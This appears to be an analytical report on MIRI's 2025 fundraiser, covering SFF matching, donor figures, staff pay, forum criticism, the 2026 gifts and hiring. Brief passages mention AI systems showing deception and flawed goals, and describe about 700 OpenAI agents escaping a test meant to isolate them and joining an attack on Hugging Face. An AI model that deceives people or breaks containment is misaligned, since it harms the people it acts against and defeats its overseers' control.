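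To calculate the extra weight, SFF's software first works out what each charity would receive without matching. It then estimates how much good the grant would do together with the outside money needed to claim it, divides that by the good the grant would do alone, and multiplies the recommenders' ratings by the result. For example, if recommenders think a second $1 million for a charity would do half as much good as the first, and the charity is certain to claim a dollar-for-dollar match of $1 million, its ratings rise by half.

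MIRI chose a dollar-for-dollar match with a deadline of 31 December 2025, the earliest date on offer. Only 4 of the 29 charities with matching pledges chose that date. It coincided with the end of the US tax year, when many people give anyway, and a close deadline gives donors a reason to act. But the early deadline also risked leaving later gifts unmatched. SFF matches gifts from large donors as well as small ones, so the $2.9 million that an anonymous donor offered in January could have secured the whole match if the deadline had been 31 March and the money had arrived by then.

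The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) figures differ slightly from MIRI's. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $1,607,000 for MIRI, made up of a $1,392,000 matching pledge and a $215,000 speculation grant, a faster kind of award that SFF makes before the main round ends. MIRI gives two totals for its campaign in the same post, $3,402,437 and $3,409,437, because the lower one adds a rounded $1.6 million to the direct donations and the higher one adds exactly $1,607,000.

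MIRI told donors it would receive the grant only if they matched it. That is clearly true of the $1,392,000 and may be true of the other $215,000. SFF attached matching conditions to $0.88 million of the round's speculation grants, but it did not list which charities were affected.

### What a matched gift achieved

It is tempting to think that a match doubles every donation. Whether it does depends on how much everyone else gives. If other donors would have claimed the full $1.6 million anyway, a $1,000 gift brings MIRI $1,000. If they would have fallen well short, it brings $2,000. For a donor who can't know the outcome in advance,

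expected gain for MIRI = gift × (1 + chance that the campaign falls short)

With a 70% chance of a shortfall, for example, a $1,000 gift is worth $1,700 to MIRI on average.

The gain to the world is smaller, because unclaimed money would go back to Jaan Tallinn, the round's only funder, as a part-time SFF employee explained in an online discussion. If Tallinn would have spent it on something 80% as useful as MIRI, moving $1,000 of his money to MIRI adds only $200 worth of good. At a 70% chance of a shortfall, the expected benefit is $140, so the match would make a $1,000 gift worth $1,140 rather than $2,000. Donors who think MIRI is no better than Tallinn's other options have no additional reason to give because of the match.

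The same employee guessed that SFF would have given only a little less if MIRI had not asked for a match. If that is right, MIRI could have received most of the $1.6 million without a public campaign. By opting for a match, it probably got a somewhat larger grant but risked losing part of it, a loss that the December donations prevented.

Matching pledges can also lead to double counting. SFF prefers them because $100,000 of its funders' money can attract another $100,000 from other people, while donors hear that their $100,000 brings in $100,000 from SFF. Both can be true if neither side would have given without the other, but the total is still only $200,000. If a donor would have given to MIRI anyway, SFF's pledge did not attract that donation.

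The match was close. SFF's rules count only money that reaches the charity by the deadline, so MIRI's January count of just over $1.6 million is the best guide to how much qualified. If the whole grant was conditional, donors barely cleared the threshold, and losing a few of the larger gifts would have cost MIRI matching money. If only the $1,392,000 was conditional, they cleared it by more than $200,000, and no small donor's gift affected the match.

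### A slow start and a late rush

MIRI received 71% of December's direct donations in the last seven days of the month. It received $514,853 in the first 24 days, or about $21,000 a day, and $1,287,584 in the last seven, or about $184,000 a day, including $582,427 on New Year's Eve.

By these figures, MIRI had about $1.22 million at the end of 30 December, $172,000 short of claiming the full $1,392,000 pledge and $380,000 short of claiming $1.6 million. Donors secured the full match on the last day.

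Some donors were clearly responding to the risk of losing the matching grant. About a week before the deadline, one supporter noticed that MIRI's public counter showed only $547,024, half of it matching money, and warned online that MIRI could lose more than $1 million of the grant. The supporter gave about $1,000 and publicised the campaign on Twitter. MIRI also credits donors who "rallied in the final stretch". But the match deadline and the tax deadline fell on the same day, so it is impossible to tell from the timing how much of the rush each one caused.

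The counter implied about $273,000 in direct donations when, by MIRI's later estimate, the true figure was probably much closer to $500,000. MIRI had not yet added cheques in the post, employers' matches and grants from donor-advised funds (accounts in which people set money aside for charity). These and similar items eventually raised the direct total from just over $1.6 million to $1,802,437. A matched gift is worth more when a shortfall is likely, so a slow counter makes giving look more valuable than it is.

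New donors outnumbered returning ones but gave less.

| | Returning donors | New donors |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 155 | 195 |
| Share of direct donations | 62% | 38% |
| Approximate amount | $1.12 million | $0.68 million |
| Average gift | $7,200 | $3,500 |

The donor numbers are estimates, and MIRI again counted all anonymous donors as one. The new donors are the more encouraging result, because they gave more in total than the whole 2019 campaign raised and had no habit of giving to MIRI. Still, most of the money came from previous supporters, some of whom presumably first gave when MIRI was still mainly a research institute. The averages are also much higher than a typical gift, since about 50 people gave roughly $5,000 or more.

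MIRI still missed its target by $2.6 million. The headline total was 57% of the target, slightly below the 60% it reached in 2019, and donors gave only 41% of the $4.4 million MIRI needed from them. Cryptocurrency prices were low that quarter, which may have reduced donations. With $13.4 million in reserve and a budget of $8 million, MIRI would have had about 1.7 years of runway, four months less than it wanted.

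### Whether it was MIRI's largest fundraiser

MIRI called the campaign its largest ever, and its headline total was indeed higher than any before. That total relies heavily on SFF.

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total raised | $2,504,625 | $951,817 | $601,120 | $3,402,437 |
| Known matching money | at least $300,000 | about $352,000 | at least $45,915 | $1,600,000 |
| Total without it | at most $2.20 million | about $0.60 million | at most $0.56 million | $1.80 million |
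| Donors | 358 | 348 | 259 or more | about 350 |
| Total as a share of that year's spending | 118% | 26% | 10% | 44% |

The 2017 total also included matching money, the $300,000 from Dan Smith and two fellow poker players, so it is fair to compare the two headline totals. But MIRI's supporters probably gave about $400,000 more in 2017 than in 2025. That gap would disappear only if MIRI had received another $400,000 in unreported matches in 2017. The 2025 figure of $1.80 million also includes some employers' matches, so donors themselves gave a little less.

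Adjusting for inflation removes most of the remaining lead. US consumer prices rose by roughly 30% between the two campaigns, so the 2017 total is worth about $3.3 million in 2025 money. MIRI was also much smaller in 2017, so that year's campaign covered more than 14 months of its spending at the time, while the 2025 campaign covered about five.

Soares (2015) reported that MIRI's summer campaign that year had raised $631,957 from 263 people, its biggest campaign to that point. Ten years later, MIRI was spending more than four times as much and had a third more donors. A bestselling book and millions of views had made its leaders far better known, but had not yet brought in large numbers of small donors.

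### Requests for a list of results

When MIRI posted the appeal on the EA Forum, a reader asked for a list of its outputs and budgets over several years. The reader understood that MIRI kept some research secret because it might be dangerous, but thought MIRI could still describe its other projects, give their costs, and say roughly how much work had gone into the secret ones. Readers had made a similar complaint about MIRI's 2024 update.

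A MIRI employee replied that the main reason was not secrecy but MIRI's wish to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one exhaustively. MIRI wanted donors who accepted that much of this would fail in return for an "occasional home run". The employee said that donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give MIRI less, and that MIRI did not feel entitled to anyone's money.

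The reply is candid, and it describes a reasonable way to run a charity. A charity whose projects must all look promising to outsiders in advance will tend to choose safe and familiar ones. But the reader had asked for an account afterwards, and this only argues against requiring approval beforehand. Donors who back risky projects need the full list more than other donors do, because they can learn little from one success unless they know how many attempts it took and what the failures cost.

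The reader asked which projects had been home runs, how MIRI could tell, and which had been justifiable failures. They named several other charities that change direction often, such as the research organisation Rethink Priorities and ALLFED, which prepares for global food crises. These groups still had to answer such questions to get money from donors who cared about effectiveness.

The employee then gave a personal view that the Agent Foundations research and the book were clear successes, and that the large research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The employee also said that projects worked only when someone with a clear and ambitious vision was in charge, that small, clear projects succeeded more often than large or vague ones, and that staff had estimated projects' chances of success fairly accurately.

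This is a better answer than the appeal gave, and it admits a costly failure. The claim about accuracy would be the most useful part for a donor, but the employee gave no forecasts or outcomes to support it. Nor did anyone say how much the successes and failures had cost. MIRI's tax return for 2024 gives only a total cost for each of two programmes, and lists three papers and three media appearances as examples of what they produced.

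The employee said that MIRI usually pays for a core administration, then decides whether each project is worth doing and finds the money for it, rather than dividing up a fixed budget. Sometimes the money comes from allies willing to fund a particular idea. MIRI's reserves had let it work this way for years, and it seems to have had no list of projects ready when it asked the public for money.

### Yudkowsky's pay

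Another commenter, the campaign's harshest critic on the forum, objected that MIRI paid Yudkowsky about $600,000 a year. The figure is correct, as MIRI reported on its tax return that it paid him $599,970 in 2024, plus $12,018 in other compensation. The total was 9.4% of its spending that year. His salary was about two and a half times that of Bourgon, the chief executive, and more than donors gave in the first 24 days of the campaign.

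His pay had been far lower before 2023. ProPublica's figures show that he earned $1.24 million from 2014 to 2022, an average of about $138,000 a year. He then earned almost as much in 2023 and 2024 combined. He was not the first person at MIRI to earn such a sum, since Edward Kmett had earned about the same in 2021.

In a later discussion, one person wrote that a donor had paid for the higher salary so that Yudkowsky could afford to change his mind about AI risk. Yudkowsky corrected this, saying he had received a one-off gift of cryptocurrency, partly for that purpose. The gift had not come through MIRI, so it doesn't explain the raise.

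He also rejected the suggestion that he would be out of a job if he decided AI was safe, pointing out that he had already changed MIRI's mission twice. The first change is good evidence for his claim, because he told MIRI's main funder that the premise of their support was wrong. The second, from research to public warning, is less relevant because he did not have to tell donors that the danger was smaller than they thought.

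Yudkowsky's 2024 pay was $411,737 more than in 2022, enough to cover about two more people at the salaries MIRI paid its other senior staff. MIRI was telling donors that a shortage of money might limit how many people it could hire. Still, a high salary is not absurd for the person who draws most of the public attention, especially after years of modest pay. One commenter argued that someone as worried about AI as Yudkowsky should give away whatever he earned above about $235,000, roughly what Soares was paid. That is a demanding standard, and donors don't need to accept it to ask why the raise was worth more than two new hires. The appeal gave staff costs only by department.

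### The technical record

The same critic questioned whether Yudkowsky understood the technology he was warning about, quoting Clara Collier's review of the book in the magazine *Asterisk*. Collier argued that modern AI works completely differently from the systems Yudkowsky imagined in 2008, but that his conclusions had not changed. Today's systems learn from huge amounts of human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking, and this might make them safer than he expected.

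The critic also recalled that around 2015 or 2016, Yudkowsky still thought symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules and concepts, was more likely to reach human-level intelligence than deep learning, in which a large network learns from data. According to the critic, he then changed his mind without explaining why.

Another commenter challenged this part of the case with a 2008 post in which Yudkowsky wrote that traditional symbolic systems would not produce general intelligence even on "a computer the size of the moon". On 18 January 2026, after the campaign ended, the critic looked up the old exchanges and added a note saying that they had misremembered important details and that readers should treat their recollections as unreliable.

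Collier's objection doesn't depend on that recollection. The employee answered that Yudkowsky's argument had never relied on a particular kind of AI. It would be extremely hard to give the right goals to any system able to do what people most want from it, such as ending wars or inventing ways to extend life. The employee said deep learning made this worse, because engineers grow such systems without understanding them. The employee compared Yudkowsky's forecasts to those of someone watching a person play chess against a very strong program. The watcher may guess the next moves wrong and still be right that the program will win.

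The chess comparison works only if we know that the program is trying to win. Whether AI systems will pursue their own goals against ours is in dispute, and how developers train them may well affect it. Another commenter pressed this objection, saying that it is fairly easy to accept that a powerful AI would be hard to make safe, but the book claims that it would kill everyone. An AI might be unsafe in less drastic ways, make a deal with people, or have no goals of its own and behave like a tool. To rule these out, Yudkowsky needs to make claims about how real systems work, so his understanding of them matters. The employee said that the book's online supplement dealt with the point about human writing at length, and that current systems already showed the deception and flawed goals MIRI had predicted.

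Another of the critic's arguments has become less convincing. They wrote that deep learning was still vastly less capable than the average human, and on some dimensions less capable than a cat. A few months later, MIRI told its readers that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry without human help.

The complaint about manners is more relevant to a fundraiser for communications work. The critic wrote that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI tended to answer disagreement with anger and insults, which would make it much harder to persuade the public. The MIRI employee's long, patient replies in the same discussion, which another reader praised, are some evidence against this, but they are weak evidence about Yudkowsky and Soares, who did not take part.

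The critic's final argument was that the $6 million for MIRI could have gone to very poor people, farm animals, or other groups working on AI safety. A charity that wants to influence national and international policy should expect hard questions, and MIRI's employee did not dispute this.

### How other funders rated MIRI

The most detailed outside assessment came from SFF's grant round. Twelve recommenders, in three groups called tracks, rated the applications for Tallinn and disagreed sharply about MIRI.

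| Source of the recommendation | Amount for MIRI |
|---|---|
| Freedom Track | $1,561,000 |
| Main Track | $46,000 |
| Fairness Track | $0 |
| Simulated recommender that averages all the ratings | $0 |

MIRI received more from the Freedom Track than any other charity on the list, and its total was the third largest. Two of that track's three members, Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz, agreed to be named. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says its process tends to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about, even if others are not. MIRI fits that description well, and it also fits its employee's description of it as a charity for donors with a taste for risk.

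Recommenders rate the value of additional money, so once the Freedom Track had put in $1.56 million, the others had less reason to add more. Their zeros don't mean that they thought MIRI worthless.

Bourgon and Soares were themselves recommenders that year, but they sat on the Main Track, which supplied only 3% of MIRI's grant. Almost all the money came from a group to which neither belonged. Their role still looks like a conflict of interest, and they could have had some indirect influence because recommenders discussed applications with one another.

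As a guide for other donors, the Survival and Flourishing Fund also published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), which shows how its recommenders would have distributed a larger budget. MIRI would have received $30,000 of an additional $5 million, or $160,000 of an additional $15 million. Of that $15 million, METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would have received $1.21 million, and the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm $840,000.

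For anyone who trusts the panel, this is the best argument against giving to MIRI in December 2025. Its members were willing to recommend $1.6 million, but thought most of the money beyond that would be better used elsewhere. A donor who agreed with the Freedom Track, or who thought an international halt was the only realistic way to avoid disaster, could reasonably conclude the opposite, since few organisations argue for a halt as openly as MIRI.

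Small donors also had to consider whether someone richer would make up the shortfall if they didn't give. In the online discussion about the slow start, one participant guessed that MIRI might be relaxed about promoting the fundraiser because it had large funders in reserve. Nothing suggests that MIRI had arranged for a large funder to step in, but in January a donor offered to give the rest of the target amount.

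## The large gifts of early 2026

In January 2026 a donor contacted MIRI and offered $2.9 million to complete its fundraising goal. Shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. MIRI announced both gifts on 8 June, in its review of the December campaign. Together the two gifts came to 3.8 times what the campaign had raised, or 7.2 times what its donors had given, not counting the matching grant.

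Moskovitz's gift is the second largest in dollars that MIRI has received, after the MKR tokens of 2021. It is larger than Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant, which also came from the fortune he shares with Cari Tuna. MIRI did not mention any limit on how quickly it could spend either gift.

The other donor is anonymous. MIRI didn't say whether this person had given before, so it could be the cryptocurrency investor of 2021 or someone new. The offer slightly exceeded MIRI's shortfall, which was a little under $2.8 million by its January count and $2.6 million by its final one. The campaign and the anonymous gift together came to $6.3 million.

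### Where the $10 million came from

The larger gift, of $10 million, looks like a personal one from Moskovitz. MIRI describes it as his donation and thanks him personally, without mentioning Tuna, Coefficient Giving or the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. In the same post, MIRI credits the matching grant to SFF, although all of that money came from Jaan Tallinn, so it would probably have named Coefficient Giving if that organization had awarded the $10 million.

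MIRI's list of top contributors offers a little more support. On 30 April it showed a total of $15.9 million from Open Philanthropy, including the $7.7 million grant from 2020. The remaining $8.2 million is too small to include a new $10 million gift. But the list didn't show the gift under Moskovitz's own name either, so MIRI may not have added it yet. An entry in the grant records of Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures would settle the question.

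Neither Moskovitz nor Coefficient Giving appears to have commented publicly on the gift, and MIRI gave no reason for it.

The gift's source affects how far other donors can treat it as a recommendation. Coefficient Giving has staff who compare charities, so a grant from it would suggest that they thought MIRI's public campaigning was worth $10 million. A personal gift would show only that Moskovitz wanted to support MIRI, perhaps for reasons that wouldn't persuade other donors. SFF's panel had recently been much less enthusiastic about giving MIRI more money.

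The gift was also much larger relative to MIRI's finances than to Moskovitz's. It would pay for 15 months of MIRI's planned work. Coacci (2025), in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, put the couple's fortune at $20 billion and their donations that year at more than $600 million by early November. The gift was equal to less than 2% of those donations, so its size is weak evidence of how strongly he favours MIRI over other causes.

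### Reserves and runway after the gifts

The table starts from the $10 million MIRI expected to hold at the end of 2025 if it raised nothing. It then adds the money from the campaign and each gift, and divides the result by MIRI's middle and high budgets for 2026.

| | Reserves, $ million | Multiple of the starting sum | Runway at $8 million a year | Runway at $10 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
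| Before the campaign | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.25 years | 1.0 year |
| After the campaign | 13.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 years | 1.3 years |
| After the anonymous gift | 16.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 years | 1.6 years |
| After Moskovitz's gift | 26.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 years | 2.6 years |

MIRI said it had "roughly tripled" its reserves. By these figures, they grew to 2.6 times the starting sum, so the claim is somewhat overstated.

MIRI probably started with less than $10 million, because it seems to have spent about $0.6 million more in 2025 than it forecast. If nothing else changed, it would have had $9.4 million before the campaign and 2.7 times as much, $25.7 million, after all the gifts, giving it a runway of 3.2 years. Good investment returns could have made up for some of the overspending.

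The claim also can't refer to the money MIRI had left when it made the announcement on 8 June. At $8 million a year, it would have spent about $3.5 million since New Year, leaving around $22.8 million. "Tripled" makes sense only if it compares reserves before and after the donations, without counting any spending in between.

Even so, MIRI had not held this much since the end of 2021, when its net assets were $29.6 million. The money would not last as long this time, because MIRI planned to spend about 50% more than it had in 2022.

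The anonymous gift alone was enough to meet MIRI's target of two years of spending in reserve. Moskovitz's $10 million was therefore almost entirely extra, and how much good it does depends on whether MIRI can grow without lowering the quality of its work. With $26.3 million, MIRI could raise its budget to about $13 million a year and still have two years of spending in reserve.

### What the campaign contributed

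The campaign clearly influenced the anonymous gift. The donor offered to complete MIRI's published goal, and the size of the offer closely followed the shortfall. The target had looked too ambitious on 31 December, but it proved useful in January, because the same offer might have been worth less than $1 million if MIRI had asked for only $4 million.

MIRI might still have received money from this donor without a campaign. Someone able to give $2.9 million might have contacted MIRI anyway or responded to a private request. MIRI had expected to spend much of 2026 raising money because it had missed its target, and it could have found this donor then. The campaign may have affected the size and timing of the gift more than the decision to give.

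The offer also makes the value of the December donations harder to judge. If the anonymous donor would have filled any gap, another $500,000 from the public would have reduced the January offer by $500,000 and left MIRI with the same total. The donor could then have spent that $500,000 on something else. This doesn't apply to donations that secured the SFF match, since a failed match would have left a larger gap, which the donor might not have filled. People giving in December also couldn't have known that the offer was coming.

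No published evidence connects Moskovitz's gift to the campaign. He gave soon after it ended, but also only a few months after Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published their book, which attracted far more attention than the fundraiser. His connection with MIRI also long predated both. The amount doesn't match anything MIRI had asked for, either. Moskovitz gave almost three times the $3.7 million that MIRI still needed after the anonymous gift to reach its $10 million stretch target.

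The appeal may still have helped by setting out a budget and a plan for using more money, which MIRI had not done in its update a year earlier. A large donor would want to see both. But MIRI could have sent Moskovitz the same information privately.

The campaign was worth the effort even without counting the large gifts. MIRI raised about $21 in direct donations for every dollar it spent on fundraising in 2025, which is the safest estimate and already a very good return. Including the anonymous gift and the match raises the figure to $73, and adding Moskovitz's gift raises it to $189.

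### Five months without an announcement

MIRI did not tell the public about the gifts for months. In 2021, it had announced Vitalik Buterin's donation the day after he made it. This time, its March newsletter didn't mention either gift, and that month its donate page still had a banner reading "Our 2025 fundraiser is live!"

The banner was probably an oversight, and MIRI may have had good reasons for the delay, such as waiting for transfers to arrive or agreeing with the donors on what to publish. But someone who gave in the spring could easily have believed that MIRI was still $2.6 million short of its goal, when it had been offered more than that in January. The offer was important information for a donor choosing between MIRI and a poorer organisation.

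### Hiring and new projects

MIRI had started to expand before the large gifts arrived. Its December 2025 job advertisement, *MIRI Comms is hiring*, sought two to eight communications staff within three months. The communications team had spent 2025 on the book launch and neglected other work. MIRI now wanted the team to try many ways of reaching the public at once, and promised a year of "ambitious experimentation".

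MIRI (2026) reported in its newsletter that its communications team had grown from 5 people to 13 by 19 March. Eight new people was the most it had hoped for. During the campaign, MIRI had said that a shortage of money might limit it to one or two, so the January offer probably allowed it to hire more, though MIRI has not said how many people it would have hired without the offer.

The speed is surprising because in 2024 MIRI thought a shortage of suitable people was the main obstacle to its communications work. It may have found better candidates after the book made it famous, or it may have needed a wider range of skills than when it was mainly looking for exceptional writers.

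The eight new staff probably used up the whole hiring budget for 2026. MIRI had set aside $0.6 million to $1 million for new people across the organisation, or $75,000 to $125,000 for each of the eight. That is a plausible cost for nine or ten months of work, but it leaves little or nothing for the policy specialists and researchers MIRI also wanted. MIRI didn't report similar growth in its technical governance team in its March or June newsletters, although that team had six new papers accepted for a workshop at a major machine learning conference.

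One product of the larger communications team is AI StopWatch, which publishes news and commentary every day, with a daily digest and a podcast. It covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction. In *Announcing* (2026), MIRI says it hopes readers who come for these subjects will become more willing to consider its views on the long-term danger.

A daily news service requires a lot of new writing, which is a change from the plan MIRI gave donors in December, when it expected to produce less new material and help other people use what it already had. The service does fit MIRI's other stated aim of responding faster to events, and it gives the new staff regular practice in explaining AI to ordinary readers. The risk is that people will read the news about jobs and ignore the argument about extinction, which few other news services offer.

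MIRI also promoted *The AI Doc*, a documentary that interviewed two of its staff but that it had no part in making. It urged supporters to see the film and said it might help people pay to buy out whole cinemas. The film's makers told MIRI they had sold around 80,000 tickets in ten days. MIRI thought this was good for a documentary but well short of the audience it wanted.

There is still little public evidence of how well MIRI's own work persuades people. In June, MIRI's newsletter mentioned a survey of opinions before and after a talk by Soares at Harvard but gave no figures. Surveys like this are more useful than counts of views or press mentions, and MIRI now has enough money to run many more.

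### An advertising campaign

In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign with the agency Don't Panic. It included outdoor advertisements in New York and a film intended for cinemas. The campaign's website, *Do not accept*, imitates the terms and conditions that people agree to without reading. It lists seven things that AI companies have supposedly signed the public up for, including systems that already escape their makers' control, and invites readers to refuse.

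rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, welcomed the investment in communication but doubted that the film would persuade anyone new to the subject. The film didn't define superintelligence or explain why it would threaten everything people love. In rcc's view, it used emotion to convince viewers that human extinction would be bad, which they already believed, and left them to visit a website for the actual argument.

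Another user replied that many people already distrust AI companies and have heard that AI might be deadly. If so, a short film can remind viewers of that fear and give them something to do about it. The website also offers more evidence than the film. Its first section describes how about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that was supposed to isolate them.

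That incident is good evidence that companies can lose control of their systems, but much weaker evidence that a more capable system would kill everyone, which is the step rcc thought the film had skipped. A cinema advertisement of a minute or two can't make the whole argument, but it could at least summarize it.

MIRI has not published the cost. Its 2026 budget included $1.2 million for outreach expenses other than staff, which could cover a small advertising campaign. A long run in cinemas in several countries could cost far more. MIRI's 2024 communications plan had relied on interviews and social media to find an audience, and the new reserves make it easier to pay to reach one.

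### Fundraising at the end of 2026

None of the latest posts on MIRI's updates page in early November 2026 announced a winter fundraiser, and no news of one has appeared since. The posts included a policy statement endorsed by MIRI's leaders, a memo on China's attitude to AI governance and a giveaway of 1,000 electronic copies of the book. MIRI opened its 2025 campaign on December 1, so it could still hold a fundraiser this year.

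Whether it needs to depends mostly on how much it has spent, which it has not yet reported. With no further income, MIRI could spend up to about $8.8 million in 2026 and still finish the year with two years of runway, if it planned to spend the same in 2027. Its middle forecast of $8 million would leave it with $18.3 million, or 2.3 years. If the new staff, the news service and the advertisements have pushed its spending to $10 million a year, it would have $16.3 million left and would need another $3.7 million to meet its two-year target, slightly more than the 2025 campaign raised.
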